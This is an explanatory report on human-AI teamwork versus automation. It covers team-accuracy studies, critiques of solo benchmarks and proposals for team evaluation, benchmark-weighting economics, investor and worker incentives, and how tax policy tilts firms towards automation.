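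Under this rule, the AI's accuracy matters only on the cases where the person accepts its answer, because the person solves the others from scratch. A developer might therefore accept lower accuracy on doubtful cases if that makes the AI both confident and right on more of the others. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model this way on one artificial dataset. The model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, but the human-AI team's average score rose from 0.593 to 0.654 points.

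The idea did worse on real data. The researchers tried two types of model on each of four datasets about lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths, and the team's actual score fell in all eight tests. In four of them it fell to 0.500, the score the team would earn if the person solved every case without the AI. Training had apparently made those models too unsure to be useful. The expected score, which the researchers calculated from the AI's own stated probabilities, usually improved. The study involved no real people, only a simulated person who was always right and perfectly rational. It shows that the most accurate AI does not necessarily make the best team, but it gives developers little reason to sacrifice accuracy in practice.

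*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) extends the idea to a less idealised person, who trusts an AI more if it agrees with them when they feel confident. An AI trained to cover people's weaknesses may disagree with them so often that they stop trusting it and ignore it when they need it. The researchers therefore trained one model to agree with people and another to correct them, and switched between the two. In simulations based on real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. But the simulated person never changes a confident answer, so agreeing with a confident mistake does no harm in the simulations. With a real person, agreeing could remove the last chance to correct the mistake.

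A more accurate AI may also give reviewers less reason to check its work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this as a rational choice. Suppose checking a case always reveals the right answer, but is only worth the effort if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the reviewer checks every case and the team gets everything right. If it is right 85% of the time, the reviewer accepts its answers unchecked, so the team is right only 85% of the time. The team remains less accurate than it was with the weaker AI until the stronger one is nearly perfect.

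Dell'Acqua tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications described people who had taken an international skills test, so the correct answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or essentially always. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate judgments.

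Recruiters followed the 85% AI's advice about 74% of the time and the 75% AI's about 53% of the time. Recruiters with no AI spent 20 seconds on each application, those with the stronger AI took about as long, and those with the weaker AI took about ten seconds longer. Recruiters with the weaker AI didn't click on significantly more of the applicant's information than those with no AI, so it isn't clear what they did with the extra time. The experiment supports the claim that a weaker AI makes people work harder, but not the claim that a good one makes them spend less time than they would alone.

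The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two groups did about equally well at deciding whether to interview candidates, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The economist Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He also points out that the instructions described the AIs in different words as well as different numbers. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", and this wording may have affected how recruiters behaved.

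Collins has a more basic objection to using a weaker AI to keep people alert. By his reading of the results, recruiters were right about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the stronger one. With the weaker AI, their corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out. The stronger AI was 85% accurate on its own, so recruiters using it would have done better if they had stopped paying attention and accepted every recommendation.

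The same problem is clearer in the group with the perfect AI. These recruiters were told that the AI was right more than 99% of the time, yet they were right on only about 85% of applications. Because the AI made no errors, every time they overruled it they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Automation bias lowers accuracy when an attentive reviewer would have corrected more errors than they introduced. These recruiters lost more accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right than by accepting its errors.

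## How do benchmarks steer AI research towards replacing people?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most are solo benchmarks, which score an AI system working without a person. Critics argue that solo benchmarks push researchers towards AI that does whole tasks alone, since making a system a better partner doesn't raise its score. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that technologists, business executives and policymakers have excess incentives to automate work instead of augmenting it. Benchmarks might explain the technologists' incentives. It is plausible that benchmarks steer research this way, but there is little direct evidence of how much.

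### From a leaderboard to a research decision

Developers training a language model want to test it after every significant change. With a solo benchmark of short questions, a program can mark thousands of answers overnight, and they can rerun the test the following week. A team evaluation, which scores a person and an AI working together, needs people each time, and the previous participants have already seen the tasks. Solo scores are therefore more practical for everyday decisions, such as which data to add or which version of a model to keep. If a program can mark the answers, developers can also train the model by rewarding it for each correct one.

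In some fields, publishing adds pressure to compare new work with the best-scoring models. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. All three who worked on software that handles human language (natural language processing) said peer reviewers expect such comparisons. The two who studied how people interact with computers and the two who worked on systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

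High scores are also good marketing. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025). Sadeghi and colleagues report that before Meta released Llama 4, it tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. The version it submitted differed substantially from the one it released.

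Benchmark designers can respond to rising scores by setting harder problems. FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, with funding from OpenAI. One of its problem-writers recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that AI solved about 2% of the problems at launch, and that the organisers expected scores to stay below 5% for years. Within months scores were between 10% and 25%, so the organisers commissioned a harder tier, again for an AI to solve alone.

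None of this necessarily favours replacing people, because a model that solves harder problems may also be more useful to a mathematician. The critics' argument also requires that a good partner have skills that solo tests don't measure and that developers therefore neglect.

### The case for testing teams

In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that these would steer AI development towards augmenting people and let researchers test qualities such as helpfulness directly. When an AI is tested alone, no person reads its explanations, so the test can't show whether they help anyone.

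Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes the team's performance as a function of two inputs:

*Y = f(K, L)*

Here *K* is the AI's computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes a person spends. Setting *L* to zero gives the score of the AI working alone, and setting *K* to zero gives the person's. For the insurer in the first section, a solo benchmark would show the AI's 90 correct claims but not that the handlers lowered the total to 84.

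The function also shows how much one more minute of a person's time improves the result, which is more informative than a single team score. If a system does well with five minutes of human help and no better with fifty, a buyer could pay for only five.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, think solo tests undervalue partner skills such as asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty, adapting to what the other person knows and helping them learn. They cite Bansal and colleagues as evidence that maximising an AI's own accuracy can make a human-AI team perform worse, but the alternative in that study did worse on real data.

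A team score can still reward replacement. The clerk who approves every claim brings the team's score up to the AI's 90, so a developer could improve the team by building an AI that needs no help and persuading people not to intervene. The forum post *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people assisted by the current generation of AI with people assisted by the next. It also suggests that the results could help to forecast full automation, if they show a trend towards the AI alone doing everything that it can do with a person. Team evaluation shows whether people still contribute, but somebody has to decide whether their contribution is worth preserving.

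Kulveit and colleagues partly deal with this by also measuring what happens to the person. The first experiment they suggest would use real software problems to compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would record the quality of the code, the time taken and how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the participants without AI before and after the session. These tests could show whether a tool that improves people's work leaves them less able to do it themselves, at least over a single session.

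They don't want to abolish solo tests. A self-driving car has to work reliably by itself, even though it shares the road with human drivers and may have people monitoring it. They propose three tiers:

1. Solo benchmarks screen for basic capability quickly and cheaply.
2. Simulated people stand in for users while developers improve how the AI collaborates.
3. Real people test systems that are close to deployment, or set a baseline for a new kind of task.

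### Cost, noise and reproducibility

The first objection to team evaluation is that using people is slow and expensive, because researchers have to recruit, train and pay them and obtain ethical approval. Kulveit and colleagues answer that shared platforms could spread the cost, and they point to Chatbot Arena and to the companies that recruit patients for clinical trials. But a visitor to Chatbot Arena can vote on two answers in a minute, while a useful team task may take an afternoon, so the two are not closely comparable.

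If people complete 60% of tasks with one model and 65% with another, researchers need about 1,470 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each attempt takes an hour, that is over 2,900 hours of people's time, or about $176,000 at $60 an hour. A company that spends hundreds of thousands of dollars on an ARC-AGI score could afford this for a major release but not for every small change in training, which is a good reason for the three tiers.

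The second objection is noise, which also accounts for part of the expense. Participants differ in skill, motivation and experience with AI, so a model can look better because it got better partners by chance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest having each participant work under several conditions, so that differences between people partly cancel out. They consider skill at working with AI a particularly important source of error and want researchers to learn to measure it first.

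Tests with human participants are harder to reproduce than solo tests. Anyone with access to the same model can rerun a solo test, but a second team of researchers will have different participants, and people are getting more used to AI. Standard protocols and a full description of the participants would help. Simulated people would help more, since every laboratory could use the same ones, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that current simulations probably understate fatigue, emotion, cognitive biases and the variety of real users. Developers could then produce an AI that works well with simulated people but badly with customers, so Kulveit and colleagues limit simulations to early screening.

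*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) already tests people working with AI. It gave programming tasks to 45 people and five language models. The models alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. This is synergy as defined in the first section, since people with AI did better than either alone.

But the designers chose the tasks to produce such a result. They accepted a task template only if a widely used model solved at most one of 20 versions of it and each of several leading models solved at most one of ten. They also added tedious work that a person would want to hand over. The experiment therefore shows that a team benchmark is practical, but it does not measure how often programming needs both partners. Its results will also become outdated, because newer models may solve tasks that the older ones could not.

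### How much weight should a noisy test get?

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party (the principal) sets rewards for another (the agent) that has its own interests. Here the principal is a benchmark designer and the agent is an AI laboratory.

In the model, the benchmark's designer announces a weight *v* for each test item, and the score is the weighted sum of the results. The laboratory then decides how much effort to put into activities such as training on more text or on more worked examples. It wants a high score but would rather spend less effort, and it dislikes the risk that its effort won't show up in the results. Its best response is to increase its effort in proportion to the weights. Expected performance on the items is then *Mv*, where the matrix *M*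 measures improvability, or how strongly performance responds to the weights.

Society values the items at *w*, which may differ from the weights in the benchmark. The designer wants to maximise the value of the improvements minus the cost of the laboratory's effort and the cost of its risk:

*W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv*

*Σ* is the noise in the results and *r* is how much the laboratory dislikes risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives *(M + rΣ)v = Mw*, so the best weights are:

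*v\* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw*

If effort on one item doesn't affect the others and their noise is unrelated, each item has a simpler formula:

*best weight = value × improvability ÷ (improvability + r × noise)*

A hypothetical two-item benchmark shows what this means for teamwork. Let *r* be 1, and suppose society values teamwork twice as much as solo skill but teamwork is much noisier to measure.

| Item | Value | Improvability | Noise | Best weight | Welfare gained |
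|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo skill | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Teamwork | 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A benchmark that leaves out teamwork gives it a weight of zero. The laboratory then makes no effort to improve teamwork, and society loses 2.0 of the possible 3.6 units of welfare.

Noise in measuring teamwork justifies giving it a lower weight. If teamwork could be measured without noise, its best weight would be 2, the same as its value. With a noise of 12, its best weight is only 0.5, less than the weight for solo skill. A designer who gave it a weight of 1 would gain nothing, because the added effort and risk would cancel the benefit. Critics of solo benchmarks are therefore right that a noisy test can be worth including, though it should count for less, as their opponents say.

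More participants or a better experimental design would also help. If they cut the noise from 12 to 4, the best weight for teamwork would rise to 1 and the welfare gained from it would double to 4.0. However, the model leaves out the resources needed to run the tests. If running the teamwork test in the original example reduced welfare by more than 2.0 units, it would be better to leave the test out.

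The example also assumes that effort on one skill has no effect on the other. Suppose instead that each improvement in solo skill brings half as much improvement in teamwork, and vice versa. A designer who could use only the solo test would give it a weight of 1.6 instead of 0.8, and would lose only about 1.5 of 7.9 units by leaving teamwork out. If each improvement in solo skill instead reduced teamwork by half as much, the lost teamwork would cancel all the value of the solo improvement. Much of the disagreement over benchmarks therefore depends on whether AI that does better alone also becomes a better partner, which the paper doesn't measure.

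### An audit of existing test items

Haupt and colleagues used the three parts of their model to audit OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests for language models. Its subjects include general knowledge, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Every item calls for a single short answer, so none tests teamwork, and the audit compares solo items with one another.

To estimate value, the researchers used a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate their tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model matched each test item to the five work activities it most resembled. When the matches were weighted by strength, only 6% were to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Between 27% and 29% were to activities where workers wanted little or no AI involvement.

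The researchers compared 317 items, 52 of them mathematical. Each mathematical item was worse, by the workers' standards, than at least one general-knowledge item.

Improvability also varied widely. Training on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the items, while pretraining on more text was the cheapest for 14%. Improving performance on an item in the pretraining group typically cost 29 times as much as on one in the worked-examples group. A benchmark that weights every item equally may therefore lead laboratories to pursue the cheap improvements, whatever their value. The researchers also found about three times as much noise, after adjusting for difficulty, in HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, as in the general-knowledge test MMLU.

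It is uncertain whether these findings apply to today's leading systems. The researchers estimated improvability from models with 4 billion parameters and noise from models in a different family with 410 million parameters, all far smaller than the leading models. They don't know whether noise becomes more or less important at larger scale. They also didn't calculate the best weights for OLMES, which would have required choosing a value for *r* and one measure of welfare.

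Workers' preferences are also a narrow measure of value because, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge, they leave out consumers, students, scientists and anyone an unsafe system might harm. A mathematics question can rank low because few workers want help with mathematics, even if progress in the field would benefit people who did not answer the survey.

### Human work as the yardstick

Some newer benchmarks replace exam questions with real work. They are more realistic, but people appear in them mainly as the standard for the AI to match.

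*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the test's launch in September 2025, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

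The AI gets complete instructions and one attempt. The test excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, so it doesn't cover finding out what a client really wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave the models less context.

The researchers also estimated how much time and money an expert could save by using the AI. In their main scenario, the expert reviews the AI's work, asks for another attempt if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task from scratch if no attempt is good enough. This includes a person in the calculation, but doesn't allow for the expert correcting work that is nearly right. The researchers calculated these savings without observing experts working this way.

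GDPval shows why cheap scoring is attractive. Each comparison took a human grader over an hour, so OpenAI built an automated grader. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading, but only the automated grader gives other developers frequent results at low cost.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures replacement more directly. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Half took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. The index is meant to help people prepare for automation,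 but a developer could equally use it as a target.

The researchers excluded projects that required human interaction because they wanted self-contained tasks that anyone could repeat. This is sensible for a benchmark of AI working alone, but it leaves out the work where a person might matter most.

Another of the index's measures, "autoflation", is the percentage by which the total cost falls if the client always picks the cheapest successful method:

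*autoflation = 1 − total cost with the cheapest method for each project ÷ total cost with freelancers*

Suppose one project costs $200 and another $600, and the AI completes the first for $10 but fails the second. The total falls from $800 to $610, so autoflation is about 24%. If a freelancer could repair the failed attempt for $150, a client would pay about $160 for both projects, plus whatever the failed attempt cost. Autoflation would still be 24%, because the formula includes only the cost of a person or an AI doing each project alone, not the savings from a person finishing the AI's work.

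GDPval's score (47.6%) and the index's (2.5%) came about a month apart. They differ partly because the index's freelance projects are longer and cover more kinds of work. Both scores are about a year old and predate several generations of models, so they are more useful for understanding how the tests work than for judging what AI can do today.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it, not how long the AI takes. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, around the point where METR considers its current tasks unreliable. The time horizon doesn't show how long a person would need with the AI's help, which for a 16-hour task could be ten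 minutes or most of the 16 hours.

### A mathematician's assistant, tested without a mathematician

Google's AI co-mathematician is a particularly clear case, because its designers built it for collaboration. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe a workspace where several AI agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs while a mathematician directs them. The system prompts the mathematician for help when it gets stuck. Zheng and colleagues say such systems should count as "human-in-the-loop by default" and researchers should measure progress accordingly.

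Its best-known result is a score of 48% (23 of 48 problems) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a record when the paper appeared in May 2026. No mathematician took part in the scored runs. The researchers built a mode that accepted no input after the question and gave a single final answer. It skipped the opening conversation about what the user wants to find out, set "solve the problem" as the only goal and stopped after 48 hours. Staff at Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither.

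The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%, so organising the agents into a team made a large difference even without a person. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the co-mathematician had no limit on its computing, whereas Epoch AI normally sets one.

The benchmark tested the system without human help, although such help was important in the paper's own examples. The mathematician M. Lackenby gave the system an open problem in group theory, and it produced a proof that one of its reviewing agents marked as flawed. Lackenby noticed that the strategy was clever and that he knew how to fill the gap. After he explained the correction, the system wrote a complete proof, which he then generalised.

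Another user, S. Rezchikov, valued the system for quickly showing him that an approach didn't work, which he thought might otherwise have taken him a week to find out. A benchmark that scores only final answers would give no points for ruling out an approach.

These examples don't provide a team score. The researchers chose which cases to present, some other users found the system less effective, and nobody gave comparable mathematicians the same problems without it. Zheng and colleagues say they used solo benchmarks because these are the best objective measures available. FrontierMath has since lost much of its value even as a solo benchmark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

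### Do benchmarks really change what researchers build?

Most of the literature assumes that benchmarks steer AI research towards replacing people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson state that benchmarks direct research. Kulveit and colleagues support the same claim by citing a 2015 paper about ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and present no new data. In the principal-agent model, the laboratory's response to the weights is an assumption. Haupt and colleagues also cite evidence from schools, health care and policing, where people shifted their effort towards whatever the authorities measured. This evidence makes a similar response by AI laboratories likely, but doesn't show how large it is.

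The interviews give more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Reviewers' expectations clearly influenced what the three language researchers compared their work with. But five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. One language researcher looked for topics that the leaderboards had missed. The participants were students and postdoctoral researchers, and people who decide what a large AI company trains next may behave quite differently. Sadeghi and colleagues also recorded only what participants said about their decisions and did not observe them making those decisions.

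Meta's submissions to Chatbot Arena are stronger evidence that companies adapt models to leaderboards. But Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, and Meta was trying to please the voters, so the episode doesn't show that tests of AI working alone lead companies to replace people. It suggests that companies would also try to game a popular benchmark for human-AI teams.

The AI co-mathematician is mixed evidence that benchmarks steer research towards replacing people. Google's researchers built it for mathematicians to work with, but they also spent time on a mode without a user so that they could enter a benchmark for AI systems working alone, and they put the result in the paper's summary. The benchmark affected how they presented the system more obviously than how they designed it.

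Companies' existing goals could also shape which benchmarks get built. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and created GDPval, and a company that already wants AI to work alone has good reason to fund tests of how well it does that. If solo benchmarks mostly reflect what companies want to build, adding team benchmarks will change less than their supporters hope. A better way to test whether benchmarks steer research would be to introduce team benchmarks in some research areas before others and record whether the work in those areas changes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its centaur evaluations as still in preparation, so there has been little chance to try this.

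People can use AI as a partner even if its developers test it working alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose automatic classifier labelled 52% of the tasks people did with its AI as augmentation in 2026, up from 47% in 2025. These figures describe how customers used the product, which may have little to do with what its developers were trying to improve.

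## Why do investors and firms pay for replacing labour?

Investors in AI companies often reason that these companies can base the price of a product that does a job on the wages of the people who did it before, and that businesses spend far more on wages than on software. Sebastian Duesterhoeft, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, told the Financial Times that AI "captures labour spend" rather than IT budgets and would at some point take over whole workflows. The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software* links this reasoning to a funding round that valued Anthropic at $350 billion. Duesterhoeft's remark shows what an investor believes, but not that AI companies will collect those wages.

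Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers at AUD 100,000 a year each and buys claims software at AUD 1,000 a year per handler. The software company earns AUD 100,000 a year. A rival vendor sells AI that settles half of the claims without a handler, replacing AUD 5 million of annual wages. If the rival charges AUD 2 million a year, it earns 20 times as much as the software company, and the insurer still saves AUD 3 million.

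An assistant that lets each handler settle twice as many claims is worth just as much, because the insurer could do the same work with 50 handlers. But its seller would find it harder to charge for that value. The seller would have to show that the software made the handlers faster, and if it charged per user, its income would halve when the team did. Outcome-based pricing, which charges for each completed piece of work, avoids that loss of income.

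The wage bill also sets only the maximum price. If several companies can settle claims equally well, competition will push the price down towards the cost of computing, and the insurer or its customers will keep most of the savings. An investor who values a company by the wages it could replace is therefore also betting that it will have few rivals.

### Where the money goes

Venture capital, which funds young private companies in return for part ownership, has moved heavily into AI. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI firms raised $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of the $427.1 billion invested worldwide, up from 30% in 2022. AI firms raised about as much in 2025 as in 2021, so much of the increase in their share since 2021 reflects a fall in investment elsewhere.

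These totals don't separate automation from augmentation, because the OECD identifies AI firms by industry category and keywords in their descriptions. Firms in IT infrastructure and hosting raised $109.3 billion, 42% of the total, and a data centre can run either a fully automated claims system or an assistant for human claims handlers. Deals of more than $100 million made up 73% of the value, so a fairly small number of decisions shaped the totals. The figures also leave out what large companies spend on their own AI.

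Some investors do fund products meant for collaboration. CNA's *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* reports that humans&, founded by former researchers from several leading AI companies, raised the $480 million in January 2026 from backers including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Its chief executive, Eric Zelikman, said its model would coordinate with people and help them do more together. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood* quotes remarks to the New York Times by co-founder Andi Peng, who had worked at Anthropic. She objected to Anthropic's emphasis on models that work for many hours alone, and said she thinks of "machines and humans as complementary".

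The humans& round was about 40 times the size of the average early-stage AI deal in 2025, so a stated aim of collaboration doesn't deter investors. But the company had not yet launched a product, and its backers may have been paying mainly for the founders' reputations. The OECD's examples include another possible exception, the $900 million raised by the maker of Cursor, a code editor. Neither deal shows how the rest of the money is divided.

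### What workers want AI to do

Investors' choices can be compared with what workers say they want. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. For each of 844 computer-based tasks, people who did that work rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do all of it for them. The survey first asked them to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs.

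The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of the favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average above 3. Several workers in that field welcomed help with workflow but didn't want AI to create the content.

Workers also rated how much collaboration each task needed on a five-level scale from none to essential. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

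The researchers then divided the tasks into four groups according to workers' wishes and the experts' ratings of what AI could do:

| | Workers want automation | Workers don't want automation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is capable** | "Green light" | "Red light" |
| **AI is not yet capable** | "R&D opportunity" | "Low priority" |

To see what start-ups were working on, they used a language model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, to the tasks. A company could match several tasks. Of all the matches, 41.0% were to tasks in the right-hand column, which they describe as a critical mismatch between investment and workers' wishes.

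The data support a weaker conclusion, that start-ups seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes, because the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly among the four groups. Workers rated 53.9% of the tasks 3 or lower on average. If 3 is the cutoff between the groups, start-ups targeted unwanted automation somewhat less often than if they had picked tasks at random.

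Matching companies to tasks and counting them doesn't show whether a product replaces workers or helps them, or how much money each company received. The survey question is similarly limited, because a handler who would gladly give up paperwork may be imagining the same job with less of it, while the employer who buys the software may be imagining fewer handlers. Because employers are usually the buyers, workers' wishes might have little influence on what start-ups sell.

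### The Turing trap

Brynjolfsson named the Turing trap after Alan Turing's "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a person. As machines get better at copying what people do, employers can replace workers more easily, so workers lose bargaining power and more of the income goes to those who own the machines. Wealth brings political influence, so workers also become less able to change how the gains are shared. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but most people would depend on the owners' willingness to share it.

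Knowledge matters to this argument because a person can't hand over everything they know. A claims handler with rare expertise can ask for higher pay and a say in how the insurer works. Once software holds the same expertise, the insurer or its supplier can own it, copy it and sell it.

Brynjolfsson thinks businesses favour replacement partly because it is easier to manage. An insurer can replace workers with a machine in one step of its claims process and measure the savings without redesigning the rest. Labour is also most companies' largest cost, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. Many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.

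He argues that these habits miss the larger gains. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Robot cashiers would have saved bookshops a little money, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) disputes this account, calling the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague, empirically undertested" and questioning whether Amazon is an example of augmentation. This doubt is reasonable because Amazon gave customers more choice but also competed with shops that employed booksellers. The paper blames an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation, and asks why people contest the automation of office work after often accepting it in factories. Brynjolfsson also worries about who controls the wealth,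 but his view and the paper's differ on whether changing what engineers build is a good way to address the problem.

### When replacing a worker pays but wastes resources

A firm may automate simply because software does the job better for less. To show that the market rewards automation too much, economists need a case in which the firm gains but society as a whole loses. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes several such cases.

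A firm can gain by replacing workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because they know how to make a very profitable product. Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a task, the worker could earn $80 in another job, and software could do the task for $90. The firm saves $10 by switching to software, but the worker loses $20 by moving to the other job, so together they are $10 worse off. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite research that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn such a premium. Managers in conflict with a union may also automate to weaken it, even if productivity suffers.

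Developers have their own reasons to build AI that replaces workers. They make what they expect customers to buy, and established AI companies already know how to sell automation. Start-ups often build on those companies' platforms or hope to be bought by them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also blame an ideology in which the field's highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human abilities. A firm that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to invest in tools for workers it doesn't expect to need.

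Their alternative is "pro-worker" AI, which makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Two of their three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance show the contrast with automation. One guides an untrained person with a screwdriver through each repair. The other advises a trained technician on which tests to run and helps them learn from difficult cases. Both keep a person in the loop, but only the second needs a technician's expertise.

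They divide new technologies into five kinds, according to whether they:

- make workers better at their existing tasks;
- make machines better at tasks that machines already do;
- move tasks from workers to machines;
- let less expert workers do what previously required an expert;
- create new tasks for people.

In their view, only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker. Others can raise or lower the value of people's skills.

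Their nine policy proposals include using government spending on health care and education to favour such tools, funding research on collaboration, enforcing competition law, giving workers more influence and changing the tax code. Public insurance programmes paid for $2.1 trillion of US health care in 2023, so the government is a large enough customer to influence what suppliers build.

The evidence that the market underinvests in pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how AI effort divides, and they rely on anecdotes. They also accept that pro-worker tools may be less feasible or less profitable than they think. A fallible assistant can also be worse than they suggest. They compare AI to a doctor's stethoscope to argue that a helpful tool, unlike an automated one, doesn't have to be nearly flawless. But a stethoscope doesn't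 recommend a diagnosis, and in the experiments described earlier, people often accepted bad advice from AI or overruled good advice.

### How taxes tilt the choice

Taxes can also make a wasteful choice profitable. Suppose a task uses $100 of resources if a person does it and $110 if software does it. Without taxes, the firm would choose the person. With illustrative taxes of 25% on labour and 5% on software, the person would cost $125 and the software $115.50. The firm would save $9.50 by choosing the software, but the task would use $10 more of resources. At these tax rates, the firm saves money by choosing software whenever it costs less than about $119 before tax.

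The example assumes that the firm bears the whole tax. If the worker instead accepted $80 in take-home pay, the firm would pay $100 including tax and keep the worker. How much taxes favour automation therefore depends on both the tax rates and how far wages adjust.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the effective US tax rate on labour, which accounts for deductions and allowances, was 25.5% to 33.5%. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of the fall came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of an investment sooner.

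In their model, the best tax rates would be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. Switching to these rates from the tax system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4.02% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. The overall welfare gain would be much smaller, equivalent to a 0.38% increase in consumption.

If the government couldn't change the existing taxes, the best policy in the model would be an extra tax of 10.15% on automation. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. In the example above, software cuts the cost from $125 to $115.50, or 7.6%, so the firm would keep the person. Employment would rise by 1.14%. But tax officials would have to decide which software replaces people and which helps them, and the same product can do both.

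US law has since moved further in favour of capital. The 2017 reforms let firms deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment and software in the first year, but the deductible share began to shrink in 2023. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 restored the full deduction permanently. A firm that rents AI by use can already deduct the fees immediately, as it does wages, so the deduction mainly helps the companies that buy the computers. An insurer that rents AI benefits only if those companies lower their prices. It still pays payroll taxes on its claims handlers' wages, but not on its AI fees.

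Brynjolfsson compares two ventures that each earn $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and income tax from workers. The comparison overstates the government's lost revenue if the thousand people would otherwise work and pay taxes elsewhere.

Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* raises a similar objection about self-checkout machines. A machine that adds little to a shop's productivity may still free a cashier to do something useful, so counting only the lost checkout work exaggerates the harm. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly the cashier finds other work and what it pays.

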